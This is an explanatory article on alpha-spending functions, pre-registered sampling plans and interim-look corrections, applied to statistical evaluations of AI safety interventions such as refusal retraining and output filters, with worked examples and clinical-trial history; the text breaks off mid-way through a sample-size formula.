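# Alpha-spending, pre-registered sampling plans and multiple-testing corrections in evaluations of AI safety interventions

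## Why does checking a safety evaluation early produce false positives?

A safety intervention is a change to an AI system meant to reduce harmful behaviour, such as extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on the model's output, or a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message). Evaluators test the intervention by running the system with and without it and comparing the results. Because those results vary by chance, the evaluators may report an effect that does not exist.

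Statisticians have several ways to limit that risk. An alpha-spending function sets in advance how much of the permitted error a study may have used by each stage of data collection. A pre-registered sampling plan is a time-stamped document, deposited before any results exist, that states what data the evaluators will collect and when they will analyse them. Multiple-testing corrections require stronger evidence when one study tests many hypotheses, as an evaluation on a dozen benchmarks does. These methods come from general statistics and have been used longest in medicine. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts that American and European drug regulators endorsed pre-specified alpha-spending in guidance that dates from 1998.

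### An evaluation with four looks

Suppose a developer has retrained a chat model to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators draw harmful prompts independently from a large pool and send up to 1,000 to the original model and up to 1,000 to the retrained one. Each set of prompts and responses is an arm of the experiment. A grader marks every response as harmful or not. The true rate of harmful responses is 10% for the original model and 6% for the retrained one, but the evaluators do not know this. They analyse the data after 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 prompts per arm. Each analysis of the data collected so far is called a look, and every look before the last is an interim look.

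The test begins from a null hypothesis, a claim that the evaluators keep unless the data speak strongly enough against it. Here the null is that retraining does not lower the rate of harmful responses. With $p_0$ for the original model's true rate and $p_1$ for the retrained model's, it reads $p_0 - p_1 \le 0$. The evaluators see only the observed rates $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$, so they divide the observed gap by the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. The result is the z statistic:

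$$z = \frac{\hat p_0 - \hat p_1}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts per arm and $\bar p$ is the share of responses that are harmful across both arms. If the two models have the same true rate, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.96 about 2.5% of the time. The p-value is the probability of a z at least as large as the observed one if the two rates were equal. If the counts at 1,000 prompts per arm equal their expected values, 100 harmful responses against 60, then z is 3.30 and the p-value is about 0.0005.

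Alpha is the permitted probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. The evaluators set it beforehand and reject the null if the p-value is at or below alpha. The example uses a one-sided test because only a fall in harmful responses would count as success. Its alpha is 0.025, which corresponds to a z threshold of 1.96. *Sequential Analysis*, an online textbook chapter, gives 0.025 as the common level for one-sided tests in clinical trials. The upper threshold of a two-sided test at 5% is also 1.96.

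A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means mistaking an ineffective retraining for a safety gain. A Type II error is failing to reject a false null, so a retraining that works goes unrecognised. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size when it exists. A single test with 1,000 prompts per arm has about 91% power to detect a fall in the harmful response rate from 10% to 6%. With 250 prompts per arm, power is only 38%, so the evaluation would usually miss an intervention that removes two fifths of the harmful responses.

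### Better, no worse, or the same

A superiority test checks whether the retrained model is better, and its alpha limits the chance of crediting an intervention that does nothing. Developers often also need a non-inferiority test, which checks that the model has not become appreciably worse in an area where nobody expects it to improve. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it refuse harmless ones too.

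To claim that a retrained model is no worse, evaluators need a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they will still accept as "no worse". The null hypothesis is then that the worsening is at least as large as the margin. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points, the original model refuses 50 of 1,000 harmless requests and the retrained model refuses 55. The observed worsening is half a point, which is 2.5 points below the margin. Dividing that distance by its standard error gives a z of 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.006, so the evaluators may report that the model is no worse. With 200 requests per arm and refusals of 10 and 11, the rates are the same, but z is 1.1 and the p-value is 0.13, so the evaluators may not make that claim.

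An ordinary test for a difference would have found no significant difference at either sample size. Such a result is poor evidence of harmlessness because anyone can get one by running a small enough evaluation. A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that any degradation is smaller than the margin, and alpha limits the chance of accepting a degradation as large as the margin.

Equivalence requires the difference to be small in both directions. A developer who replaces an expensive output filter with a cheap one may want it to block about the same share of responses, because blocking too few lets harm through and blocking too many frustrates users. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin in one direction or the other. The standard procedure is to test each direction separately and claim equivalence only if both tests reject their null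 hypotheses. Here a Type I error means treating two filters as interchangeable when they differ by the margin or more.

Checking results early inflates the Type I error of all these tests in the same way, but the consequences differ. A false positive in a superiority test leads evaluators to conclude that a useless safeguard works, while one in a non-inferiority test leads them to miss damage to the model.

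### A wandering statistic and a fixed line

Alpha is a limit on a procedure's false positive rate over many uses. *Error control*, a chapter from the same textbook, describes the aim as limiting the percentage of incorrect claims to a chosen maximum when the method's assumptions hold. One easily forgotten assumption is that the decision comes at the planned endpoint. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) points out that a classical test controls Type I error only under that condition.

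Suppose the retraining has no effect, so both models respond harmfully 10% of the time. The evaluators check the results four times and stop to announce an improvement as soon as z exceeds 1.96. At any single look chosen beforehand, z has a 2.5% chance of exceeding 1.96. But the evaluators will claim an improvement if z exceeds 1.96 at any of the four looks, so their chance of a false positive is higher than 2.5%.

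To see how much likelier, split the data into four batches of 250 prompts per arm and write $X_1, \dots, X_4$ for the z statistic of each batch alone. Under the null these are four independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The accumulated statistic at look $k$ is then, very nearly,

$$Z_k = \frac{X_1 + \dots + X_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The sum in the numerator is a random walk. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996), the manual of an early program for trial monitoring, uses Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk, and treats a stopping rule as a boundary that the path may cross. A real effect makes the path drift. Without one, the path still fluctuates randomly, and each look is another chance to find it past the boundary and report a false positive.

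Small chance differences affect z most early in the evaluation. After 250 prompts per arm, 30 harmful responses from the original model against 17 from the retrained one give a z of 1.99, enough to stop. If the gap is still 13 responses after the remaining 750 prompts per arm, with totals of 100 and 87, z falls to 1.00.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, show how an early check can produce a false positive in a simulated trial where both treatments succeed 30% of the time. The difference was not significant with 142 participants per arm, but it was with 143, when there were 45 successes against 29 (two-sided p = 0.042). At the end of the trial, the same difference of 16 successes gave a p-value of 0.212.

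Test results also fluctuate between looks in real trials. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, re-analysed a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma as though its organisers had checked the results five times. Converted to z-scores, his results were 1.28, 0.96 and 0.20 at the first three looks and 2.06 at the fifth, when tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. An organiser applying the ordinary 5% test at the fifth look would have concluded that the first combination was better. Pocock, who had allowed for five looks, called its superiority "interesting but inconclusive".

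What a valid procedure must achieve is simple to write down. The condition in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* is that the lines $u_1, \dots, u_K$ for the $K$ looks satisfy

$$\Pr(Z_k \ge u_k \text{ for some } k \le K) = \alpha$$

when the true effect is zero. Four lines at 1.96 fail it. The first look contributes 2.5 percentage points of error, the second about 1.7 more, the third 1.2 and the fourth 0.9, for a total of roughly 6.3%. The evaluators believe they are running a 2.5% risk and are running two and a half times that. Bringing the total back down takes a stricter stopping boundary, that is, a higher value for z to pass at some or all of the looks.

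### How large the inflation gets

In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how much repeated looks at accumulating data raise the false positive rate. The second column below gives their figures, as Pocock tabulated them, for a two-sided 5% test with equally spaced looks and a normally distributed outcome. The other two columns show the error rate if every look used entirely new data, and the sum of the significance levels across looks.

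| Looks | Actual Type I error | If the looks were independent | Sum of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 19% | 20% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% | 100% |

The actual false-positive rate stays well below the sum of the rates at each look because the looks share data. At the second look, the evaluators have already analysed half the data, so a false positive at the first look makes one at the second more likely. The probability of at least one false positive in two looks is 5% plus 5% minus the probability of a false positive at both. That last probability would be only 0.25% if the looks were independent, but it is about 1.7% when they share half their data, which brings the total to a little over 8%. The correlation between the test statistics at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the smaller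 sample size to the larger. It is 0.71 between 250 and 500 prompts and 0.87 between 750 and 1,000, which is why the later looks in the example added less error than the earlier ones.

The overlap in data between looks slows the growth of the false positive rate but does not stop it. *Sequential Analysis* gives a rate of 37.4% for 100 looks and 53.0% for 1,000. In Pocock's table, the rate approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit, so an evaluator who never adjusts the significance threshold will eventually find an effect even if none exists. Each tenfold increase in the number of looks adds roughly 14 to 18 percentage points, because the standardised statistic varies about as much between 100 and 1,000 observations as between 10 and 100.

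These figures assume a normal outcome, but harmful-or-not is a yes/no outcome, which produces somewhat fewer false positives when samples are tiny. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces Armitage's figures for testing after every matched pair, where ten tests bring the false-positive rate to 5.5% for yes/no outcomes and 19.4% for normal ones. The yes/no rate is lower because a handful of yes/no results cannot reach significance. Even five pairs that all point the same way give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. This protection fades as data accumulate, and after 100 pairs the yes/no rate is already 22.7%. With 250 prompts per arm at the first look, the normal figures are close enough.

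Recent simulations closer to AI practice show inflation of the same order or worse. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models answering 2,000 items. When they checked the ranking 200 times with standard methods at a nominal 5% error rate, the leaderboard contained at least one false statement in 30% of runs with one test and 51% with another. With a single planned check, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%. Both methods already corrected for the many pairs of models compared, so the increase came from the repeated checking. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) also reports severe inflation in survey experiments when an ordinary p-value is checked after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500.

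### Wrong activations in a September 2026 simulation

The errors described so far are in reporting, but in an automated system a false positive can also change what the system does. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, studied a program that decides whether to replace the current monitoring rule with a new one proposed by an AI component. The new rule should be activated only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time. To compare ways of making this decision, Lanotte simulated it 1,000 times at each of several true success rates, using up to 6,000 synthetic yes/no outcomes per run.

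One procedure reused an exact test, designed for a single analysis at a fixed time, as the outcomes accumulated. When the true success rate was 89.0%, just short of the requirement, this test wrongly activated the rule in 56 of 1,000 runs. At 89.9%, it did so in 190. Two adjusted procedures were applied to the same outcomes. One was an exact test that spread its permitted error over all the looks, and the other was a more cautious bound that makes weaker assumptions about the data. Neither activated a deficient rule in any run.

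A true rate of 89.0% pulls the accumulating average away from the line, so wrong activations mostly happen early (the median came after 107 outcomes). At 89.9% the pull is ten times weaker and the average stays within reach of the line for much longer, which explains the jump from 56 to 190. Inflation is therefore worst for interventions that almost meet the standard, so a designer who tested the procedure only on clearly deficient rules would underestimate it.

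Correcting for repeated checks required more data. For a rule with a true success rate of 98%, all three procedures activated it in every run, but the reused fixed-time test needed a median of 54 outcomes, the adjusted exact test 240 and the cautious bound 1,461. The fixed-time test was faster partly because of the same looseness that produced the wrong activations. The gap between the other two shows that the choice of correction can add far more outcomes than the decision to correct. Wrong activations could be counted because the data were artificial and the success rate was known. These data show how the procedures behave, but not how often real evaluators make the mistake of reusing a fixed-time test.

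### Does peeking at least find more real effects?

*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* observes that peeking raises power as well as Type I error, so its net effect on the literature has to be calculated. An evaluator could reasonably argue that missing a useful safeguard is worse than adopting a useless one, and that extra looks make a miss less likely.

Even if the premise is sound, unadjusted peeking is a poor way to act on it. In the running example, the four unadjusted looks give a Type I error rate of about 6.3%. An evaluator who accepts that rate could set alpha at 0.063, test once at 1,000 prompts per arm, and have power of about 96% instead of 91%. No scheme of looks with the same error rate and maximum sample can have higher power, because the single final test uses all the data. The real benefit of early looks is that they can make the evaluation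 smaller when the effect is large, and adjusted looks can do this too.

Stopping early also exaggerates an intervention's benefit, even when the benefit is real. For z to pass 1.96 at the first look, the observed fall in harmful responses must be at least about 4.8 percentage points. The true fall in the example is 4 points, so every evaluation that stops at the first look overstates it.

### Why AI evaluations invite early looks

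Clinical trials had this problem even when checking interim results was slow and laborious. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials in the 1970s and found that 33 had analysed interim results, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 trials that answered the question about stopping rules, 22 had none. The median trial recruited 33 patients a year. A language model evaluation can collect a thousand responses in an afternoon, and nothing in the procedure prevents evaluators from checking the results after each one.

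In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) warned AI researchers about false positives from early checks. They found that typical budgets for human ratings were too small to distinguish most pairs of machine translation systems, and recommended interim tests planned in advance to use those budgets more efficiently. Small budgets also make unplanned checks tempting, because when most comparisons end without a clear answer, the natural next step is to collect a little more data and test again.

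An evaluator can send a model another 250 prompts with one command, whereas recruiting another 250 patients takes years at the pace Pocock found. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often regard adding participants and re-testing as a legitimate way to gain power. It would be legitimate if they also added data after a significant result. In practice, they run another batch when z is 1.8 but write up the result when z is 2.1. This produces more false positives because a result that misses the threshold gets another chance to cross it by luck, and one that has already crossed it by luck is not re-tested.

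Even when each sample is cheap, the total cost of an evaluation gives evaluators a reason to stop early. Khosravi and Huo describe evaluators who cut a run short when the ranking seems clear and extend it only when two models seem close. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing models that read images, makes the same point about evaluations run through an interface that charges for every query. Such runs routinely end early because the budget runs out, the provider withdraws the model, or the interim results look good enough.

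Those reasons for stopping early are not equally likely to produce false positives. A provider that withdraws a model does so regardless of the evaluation's results, so a single test on the data collected by then keeps its 2.5% false-positive rate, provided that the evaluators would not have stopped on an earlier result. Stopping because of interim results raises that rate, because it selects moments when chance has made the intervention look effective. A live dashboard makes this selection hard to notice. If the running score updates after every response and a team member can end the run on seeing it, every update is a look, even if no one computes a p-value, so an evaluation with four planned looks may have had hundreds.

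Release deadlines work in a similar way. A date that the developer sets in advance and keeps regardless of the results does not raise the false positive rate. The rate rises if the developer ships the model a week early after a good score at 500 prompts, but has the evaluators test another batch after a poor one.

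## How does an alpha-spending function set the threshold at each look?

Four looks without adjustment raise the error rate from 2.5% to 6.3%. Infinitely many sets of four thresholds would bring it back to 2.5%, because a stricter threshold at one look allows a more lenient one at another. Two sets from the 1970s became standard in clinical trials.

Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, divided patient entry into equal-sized groups and repeated a significance test after each group, using the same threshold at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start high and fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ at look $k$. For four looks at a one-sided alpha of 0.025, the University of Washington course slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023) give Pocock's threshold as 2.361 throughout and O'Brien and Fleming's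 as 4.048, 2.862, 2.337 and 2.024.

If 8% of all responses are harmful, as in the running example, O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires a gap of about 25 harmful responses between the two models, whether each model has answered 250 prompts or 1,000. Under Pocock's rule, the required gap grows from about 14 responses at the first look to 20, 25 and finally 29.

### A trial that did not keep to its timetable

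Both rules assume that the investigators know the number of looks in advance and space them equally. This is hard to guarantee, as the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial showed when it compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. According to DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, the trial's monitoring board planned seven meetings and used O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds. At the sixth meeting the test statistic was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early.

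Critics then pointed out that the board had met by the calendar, so the number of deaths between meetings varied, whereas the thresholds had been calculated for equal numbers. It was also unclear which threshold would have applied if the board had called an extra meeting. Evaluators of a language model can easily face the same problem. If the provider's query limit interrupts a run after 610 prompts, a table of thresholds for 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 prompts has no entry for that number.

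In 1982, Eric Slud and L. J. Wei suggested that investigators decide beforehand how much of alpha each look may use. They assigned an amount to each numbered look, so the number of looks still had to be fixed. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) removed that requirement by tying the amounts to the quantity of data instead.

They measured that quantity by the information fraction $t$, the statistical information gathered so far divided by the planned maximum. Information is one divided by the variance of the estimated effect. When prompts are drawn independently, information grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so 250 of a planned 1,000 prompts per arm give $t = 0.25$. Related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

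The alpha-spending function $\alpha(t)$ gives the amount of alpha that the evaluation may have used by information fraction $t$. It never decreases, and it satisfies

$$\alpha(0) = 0, \qquad \alpha(1) = \alpha.$$

If the intervention has no effect, $\alpha(t)$ is the probability that the evaluation has stopped with a false positive by the look at $t$. An ordinary single test is the special case in which the function stays at zero until $t = 1$ and then jumps to alpha.

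### From the function to the thresholds

Write $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_K$ for the information fractions at the looks, $Z_k$ for the z statistic at look $k$ and $b_k$ for the stopping boundary there. The boundary has to satisfy

$$\Pr(Z_1 < b_1, \dots, Z_{k-1} < b_{k-1},\ Z_k \ge b_k) = \alpha(t_k) - \alpha(t_{k-1})$$

when the true effect is zero. The left side is the probability that z crosses a boundary for the first time at look $k$. An evaluation can have only one first crossing, so these probabilities add up across the looks, and their total is $\alpha(1)$, which is alpha.

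The first boundary needs no more than a table of the normal distribution. With $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $x$, it is $b_1 = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha(t_1))$. The later boundaries also depend on how z at one look relates to z at the next. If $X$ is the z statistic of the new data alone, then for two looks $j < k$

$$Z_k = \sqrt{\frac{t_j}{t_k}}\,Z_j + \sqrt{1 - \frac{t_j}{t_k}}\,X.$$

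$X$ is independent of $Z_j$, so the two z statistics have the same correlation as before, $\sqrt{t_j/t_k}$.

An alpha-spending function might allow a total false-positive probability of 0.0089 by $t = 0.25$ and 0.0155 by $t = 0.5$. The first boundary is then 2.37, because a standard normal variable exceeds 2.37 with probability 0.0089. That leaves 0.0066 for new false positives at the second look. If the second boundary is also 2.37, z exceeds it under the null with probability of about 0.0089. But in roughly a quarter of those cases, z also exceeded 2.37 at the first look, so the evaluation has already stopped. The remaining cases have a probability of about 0.0066, which matches the allowance, so 2.37 is the right boundary for the second look too.

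From the third look on, the calculation has to keep track of all the paths that have not yet crossed. Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, set out the standard recursion, which goes back to the work of Armitage, McPherson and Rowe in 1969. Let $f_k(z)$ describe how the z statistics of the evaluations still running are distributed when look $k$ arrives, and let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density. With no true effect, $f_1 = \varphi$ and

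$$f_k(z) = \int_{-\infty}^{b_{k-1}} f_{k-1}(u)\,\sqrt{\frac{t_k}{t_k - t_{k-1}}}\;\varphi\!\left(\frac{z\sqrt{t_k} - u\sqrt{t_{k-1}}}{\sqrt{t_k - t_{k-1}}}\right)du.$$

The integral stops at $b_{k-1}$ because testing has already stopped for any path above that value. For each remaining value $u$, the second factor describes how far the new data may move the statistic. The boundary $b_k$ is set so that the area under $f_k$ above it equals $\alpha(t_k) - \alpha(t_{k-1})$.

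No simple formula gives the threshold, so the program that accompanies *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* searches for it. The program starts from a guess, calculates the crossing probability by numerical integration, and adjusts the guess until that probability matches the alpha allotted to that look. Free packages for the statistical language R now do the same.

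The recursion applies outside medicine because it requires only that the successive z statistics be jointly normal with the correlations above. This condition holds approximately in large samples for comparisons of means, proportions and survival times. A non-inferiority test can use the same boundaries, because the margin shifts the null hypothesis without changing the correlations. Zhu and Hu (2010), in *Sequential Monitoring of Response-Adaptive Randomized Clinical Trials*, proved that the same joint distribution holds even in trials that use incoming results to adjust the share of patients who receive each treatment.

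### Why not just divide alpha by the number of looks?

Evaluators could avoid the integration by splitting alpha across the looks. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) describes this method for online experiments. The experimenter chooses amounts $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ that add up to alpha and stops at look $k$ if the p-value there is at most $\alpha_k$. The probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the false-positive probabilities at each look, so the overall false-positive probability is at most alpha.

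That argument doesn't account for the correlation between looks, so it sets a stricter boundary than necessary. Dividing 0.025 equally among four looks gives 0.00625 each, which puts the boundary at 2.50 instead of Pocock's 2.36. The actual Type I error is then only about 1.8%, which leaves more than a quarter of the evaluators' 2.5% unused.

Dividing alpha has the advantage that it doesn't require knowing the correlation or assuming that the z statistics are jointly normal. The Haybittle-Peto method, an old version that remains popular because it is simple, uses a p-value threshold of 0.001 at each interim look and keeps the rest of alpha for the final test. With three interim looks, the final test has 0.022 left, which gives a z boundary of 2.01, close to the 1.96 of a single test.

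The boundary at the third look is 3.09, so an evaluation whose z is 2.8 after 750 prompts must continue. If z then drops to 2.1 by 1,000 prompts, the evaluators may claim success, even though the last batch weakened the evidence. The University of Washington slides call this a reversal of fortune. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary falls as steeply as any boundary can without allowing it.

### Three common spending functions

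Lan and DeMets derived a function that approximates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary by imagining that evaluators check the data continuously. Let $B(t) = \sqrt{t}\,Z(t)$, a rescaled z that behaves like a running total. If the intervention has no effect, $B(t)$ follows Brownian motion without drift. O'Brien and Fleming's falling boundary for z is a flat line for $B$, so their rule requires roughly the same gap in the number of harmful responses at every look.

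Suppose the flat line is at height $c$. Once a path has touched the line, it is equally likely to be above or below it at any later time $t$. The probability of having touched it by time $t$ is therefore twice the probability of being above it at time $t$, or $2 - 2\Phi(c/\sqrt{t})$. For this to equal alpha at $t = 1$, $c$ must be $z_{\alpha/2}$, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. The O'Brien-Fleming-like spending function is

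$$\alpha(t) = 2 - 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right).$$

With a one-sided alpha of 0.025, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 2.2414.

Pocock's flat boundary for z has no continuous counterpart. If someone monitors continuously from the first instant, z crosses any flat line with certainty, however high the line is. Lan and DeMets instead chose a simple formula whose boundaries come out close to Pocock's:

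$$\alpha(t) = \alpha \ln\bigl(1 + (e-1)\,t\bigr).$$

Halfway through the data, this Pocock-like function has spent 62% of alpha. The O'Brien-Fleming-like function has spent 6%.

The power family, $\alpha(t) = \alpha t^m$, lets evaluators choose how quickly to spend alpha by setting the exponent $m$. With $m = 1$ they spend it evenly and have used half by the midpoint, while with $m = 3$ they have used an eighth. *Spending functions*, a chapter of the manual for the R package gsDesign, describes the boundaries for $m = 3$ as similar to O'Brien and Fleming's. For five equally spaced looks at a one-sided alpha of 0.025, Lan and DeMets tabulated boundaries that fall from 4.90 to 2.03 under the O'Brien-Fleming-like function, from 2.58 to 2.28 under even spending, and from 2.44 to 2.39 under the Pocock-like function.

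Lan and DeMets considered the O'Brien-Fleming-like boundary needlessly strict at the start, especially with many looks, and suggested capping it at 3.5. The cap barely changes the later boundaries. In their example with five looks and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, it lowers the first boundary from 4.23 to 3.50, raises the second from 2.89 to 2.91, and leaves the other three unchanged to two decimal places.

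### The thresholds in the running example

The table applies two of these functions to the four looks of the retraining evaluation. Its last column shows z if the counts of harmful responses equal their expected values, which are 25 against 15 at the first look, then 50 against 30, 75 against 45 and 100 against 60.

| Prompts per arm | O'Brien-Fleming-like: alpha spent | Boundary | Pocock-like: alpha spent | Boundary | z |
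|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.000007 | 4.33 | 0.0089 | 2.37 | 1.65 |
| 500 | 0.0015 | 2.96 | 0.0155 | 2.37 | 2.33 |
| 750 | 0.0097 | 2.36 | 0.0207 | 2.36 | 2.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 2.01 | 0.025 | 2.35 | 3.30 |

Evaluators who use an unadjusted test stop at the second look, since the test statistic of 2.33 exceeds 1.96. Under either spending function they continue to the third look and stop there, since 2.86 exceeds both boundaries, using a quarter fewer prompts than a single test at 1,000. The statistic at the second look is just below the Pocock-like boundary, and one fewer harmful response from the retrained model would have ended the evaluation there under that boundary.

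The choice of function matters more when the effect is much larger or smaller than expected. Suppose the original model gives 25 harmful responses in its first 250. With Pocock-like spending, the evaluators can stop at once if the retrained model gives 11 or fewer. With O'Brien-Fleming-like spending, it must give 2 or fewer, so in practice they will almost never stop at the first look. (The normal approximation is also crude so far out in the tail, and the exact value of 4.33 deserves little trust with so few harmful responses.)

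At the final look, the Pocock-like boundary is the stricter of the two. Suppose the original model has given 100 harmful responses in 1,000. With a single planned test, evaluators can declare an improvement if the retrained model has given 75 or fewer. The O'Brien-Fleming-like boundary requires 74 or fewer, so the three interim looks lower the threshold by only one response. The Pocock-like boundary requires 70 or fewer, and evaluators need a larger maximum sample to recover the lost power. According to the University of Washington slides, Pocock himself recommends against his procedure.

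*Sequential Analysis* does, however, recommend Pocock-like spending when researchers are very unsure how large the effect is, because it makes them more likely to stop early if the effect turns out to be large. Pocock-like spending therefore suits an evaluation in which experts must grade every response by hand. The O'Brien-Fleming-like function is better when prompts are easy to add and the interim looks are mainly for catching a broken grader or a misconfigured model, because it barely changes the threshold for the final test.

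### Two-sided tests and misprinted formulas

Evaluators may want a two-sided test if the retraining could also make the model more harmful. Lan and DeMets handle this by halving alpha, computing a one-sided boundary at that level and mirroring it below zero. A two-sided 5% test then has the same upper boundary as a one-sided 2.5% test. The R package ldbounds, which the University of Washington slides use, follows this convention.

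In their 1994 review, DeMets and Lan instead set $\alpha(t)$ equal to the probability that z has crossed either the upper or the lower boundary. Taken literally with an alpha of 0.05, their O'Brien-Fleming-like formula contains 1.96 where the halved version contains 2.2414. The boundary at $t = 0.25$ is then 3.92 instead of 4.33. Both versions keep the total error at 5%, but a plan that mentions only "O'Brien-Fleming-like spending, two-sided 5%" does not determine the first boundary, so evaluators should write out the formula and name the software.

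Anyone who copies a spending-function formula should check it first. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* has $z_\alpha$ in the O'Brien-Fleming-like function where it should have $z_{\alpha/2}$, which would allow a total error of twice alpha. RDocumentation's *sfLDOF*, a help page for gsDesign, omits the factor alpha from the Pocock-like function. Both mistakes show up at $t = 1$, where the function must equal alpha.

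### What happens when a look moves?

Each boundary depends on the spending function and the looks up to that point, not on the number or timing of later looks. Evaluators who don't keep to their timetable can therefore calculate the actual information fraction, find the cumulative alpha the function allows at that fraction, and compute the boundary for the current look without changing earlier ones.

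Suppose the evaluation uses O'Brien-Fleming-like spending and an outage delays the second look from 500 to 600 prompts per arm. By $t = 0.6$ the function allows 0.0038 instead of 0.0015, so the boundary is 2.67 rather than 2.96. If the evaluators instead look at 500 as planned and their manager asks for an extra look at 600, they can spend the difference of 0.0023 on the extra look, which gives it a boundary of about 2.71. The boundary at 750 then rises slightly because less alpha is left for that look. If they skip the look at 750, its share of alpha passes to the final test, whose boundary drops from 2.01 to 1.97.

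These corrections are usually small. In an example in *Sequential Analysis*, a study with Pocock-like spending has three planned looks and a maximum of 198 observations, but the first look happens after 76 observations instead of 66. The two-sided significance level for that look rises from 0.0226 to 0.0253, and the level for the second look falls from 0.0217 to 0.0204.

The last look needs more care if the final sample size differs from the planned maximum, because that maximum is the denominator of $t$. *Spending functions* describes a trial planned for 881 patients that made its final analysis at 875. The software evaluated the function at 875/881, just below 1, so it spent only 0.0243 of the available 0.025. If no more data will come, for reasons unrelated to the results, the investigators may spend all the remaining alpha at the last look. When a study exceeds its planned maximum, they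 keep a record of the alpha actually spent at the earlier looks, recompute the correlations with the true sample sizes and give the remaining alpha to the final test. If the study in *Sequential Analysis* ends with 206 observations instead of 198, its final significance level is 0.0208 instead of 0.0216.

Evaluators may also keep collecting data after the test statistic crosses a boundary, perhaps because they want more data on one type of prompt. In theory the null hypothesis stays rejected whatever the later data show. DeMets and Lan observe that clinicians, and even statisticians, feel uneasy about claiming success if later data look worse. They describe a way to recover the alpha already spent. The investigators give up the earlier rejection, treat the past boundaries as infinitely high and recompute the next one. In the running example, evaluators who did this at the third look would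 face a final boundary of 1.96.

### Why the results must not set the timetable

All these adjustments assume that the reason for moving a look has nothing to do with the results. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* states that the method requires the amount of information at each look to be independent of the estimated effects. A look moved because of an outage meets this condition, as does one moved by a manager who has not seen the scores.

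Evaluators using Pocock-like spending might have a z of 2.33 after 500 prompts, just under the boundary, and decide to look again after another 20. Had z been 0.5, they would have waited until 750. The computed boundaries would be correct if evaluators always looked at 520 or never did. But here, runs with a high z get an extra look at 520, while runs with a low z skip it and face a slightly lower boundary at 750 than they would after a look at 520. Each run gets the schedule that gives it the better chance of crossing a boundary, so the overall error can exceed alpha.

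With a smooth spending function, this manoeuvre gains little. Between 500 and 520 prompts the Pocock-like function releases less than 0.0005 of alpha, which puts the boundary for the extra look at about 2.5. To cross it, z must rise much further than the 2.37 the evaluators hoped would be enough. DeMets and Lan report from their earlier work that, with either of their 1983 functions, the total error changes very little even when investigators more than double the frequency of looks after a strong trend. They also cite a 1992 study by Michael Proschan and colleagues, which found that the worst possible abuse of the method can double the total error, although with the usual spending functions even calculated attempts raised it only slightly.

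That evidence concerns clinical trials with a handful of meetings. AI evaluators should not rely on it too heavily, because a script that monitors a running score can time hundreds of looks based on the results. They can avoid the question by triggering looks at fixed prompt counts or fixed times, or by letting someone who cannot see the scores decide when to look.

The spending function must also be fixed before the first result. Evaluators who choose it after the first look could adopt Pocock-like spending if z has passed 2.37, which lets them stop, and O'Brien-Fleming-like spending otherwise, which gives them the more lenient final test. Each function alone would limit the error rate to 2.5%, but choosing between them in this way raises it to a little over 3%. The planned maximum sample size must be fixed in advance too. If evaluators extend the run from 1,000 to 1,500 prompts per arm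 because z looks promising, they change every later value of $t$ in response to the data, and boundaries computed from those values no longer guarantee the stated error rate.

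## How large must the evaluation be, and when should it stop without a positive result?

The maximum of 1,000 prompts per arm in the running example was a round number. Evaluators would normally derive it from alpha, the power they want and the smallest improvement worth detecting. For a single test of two proportions, the number of prompts per arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

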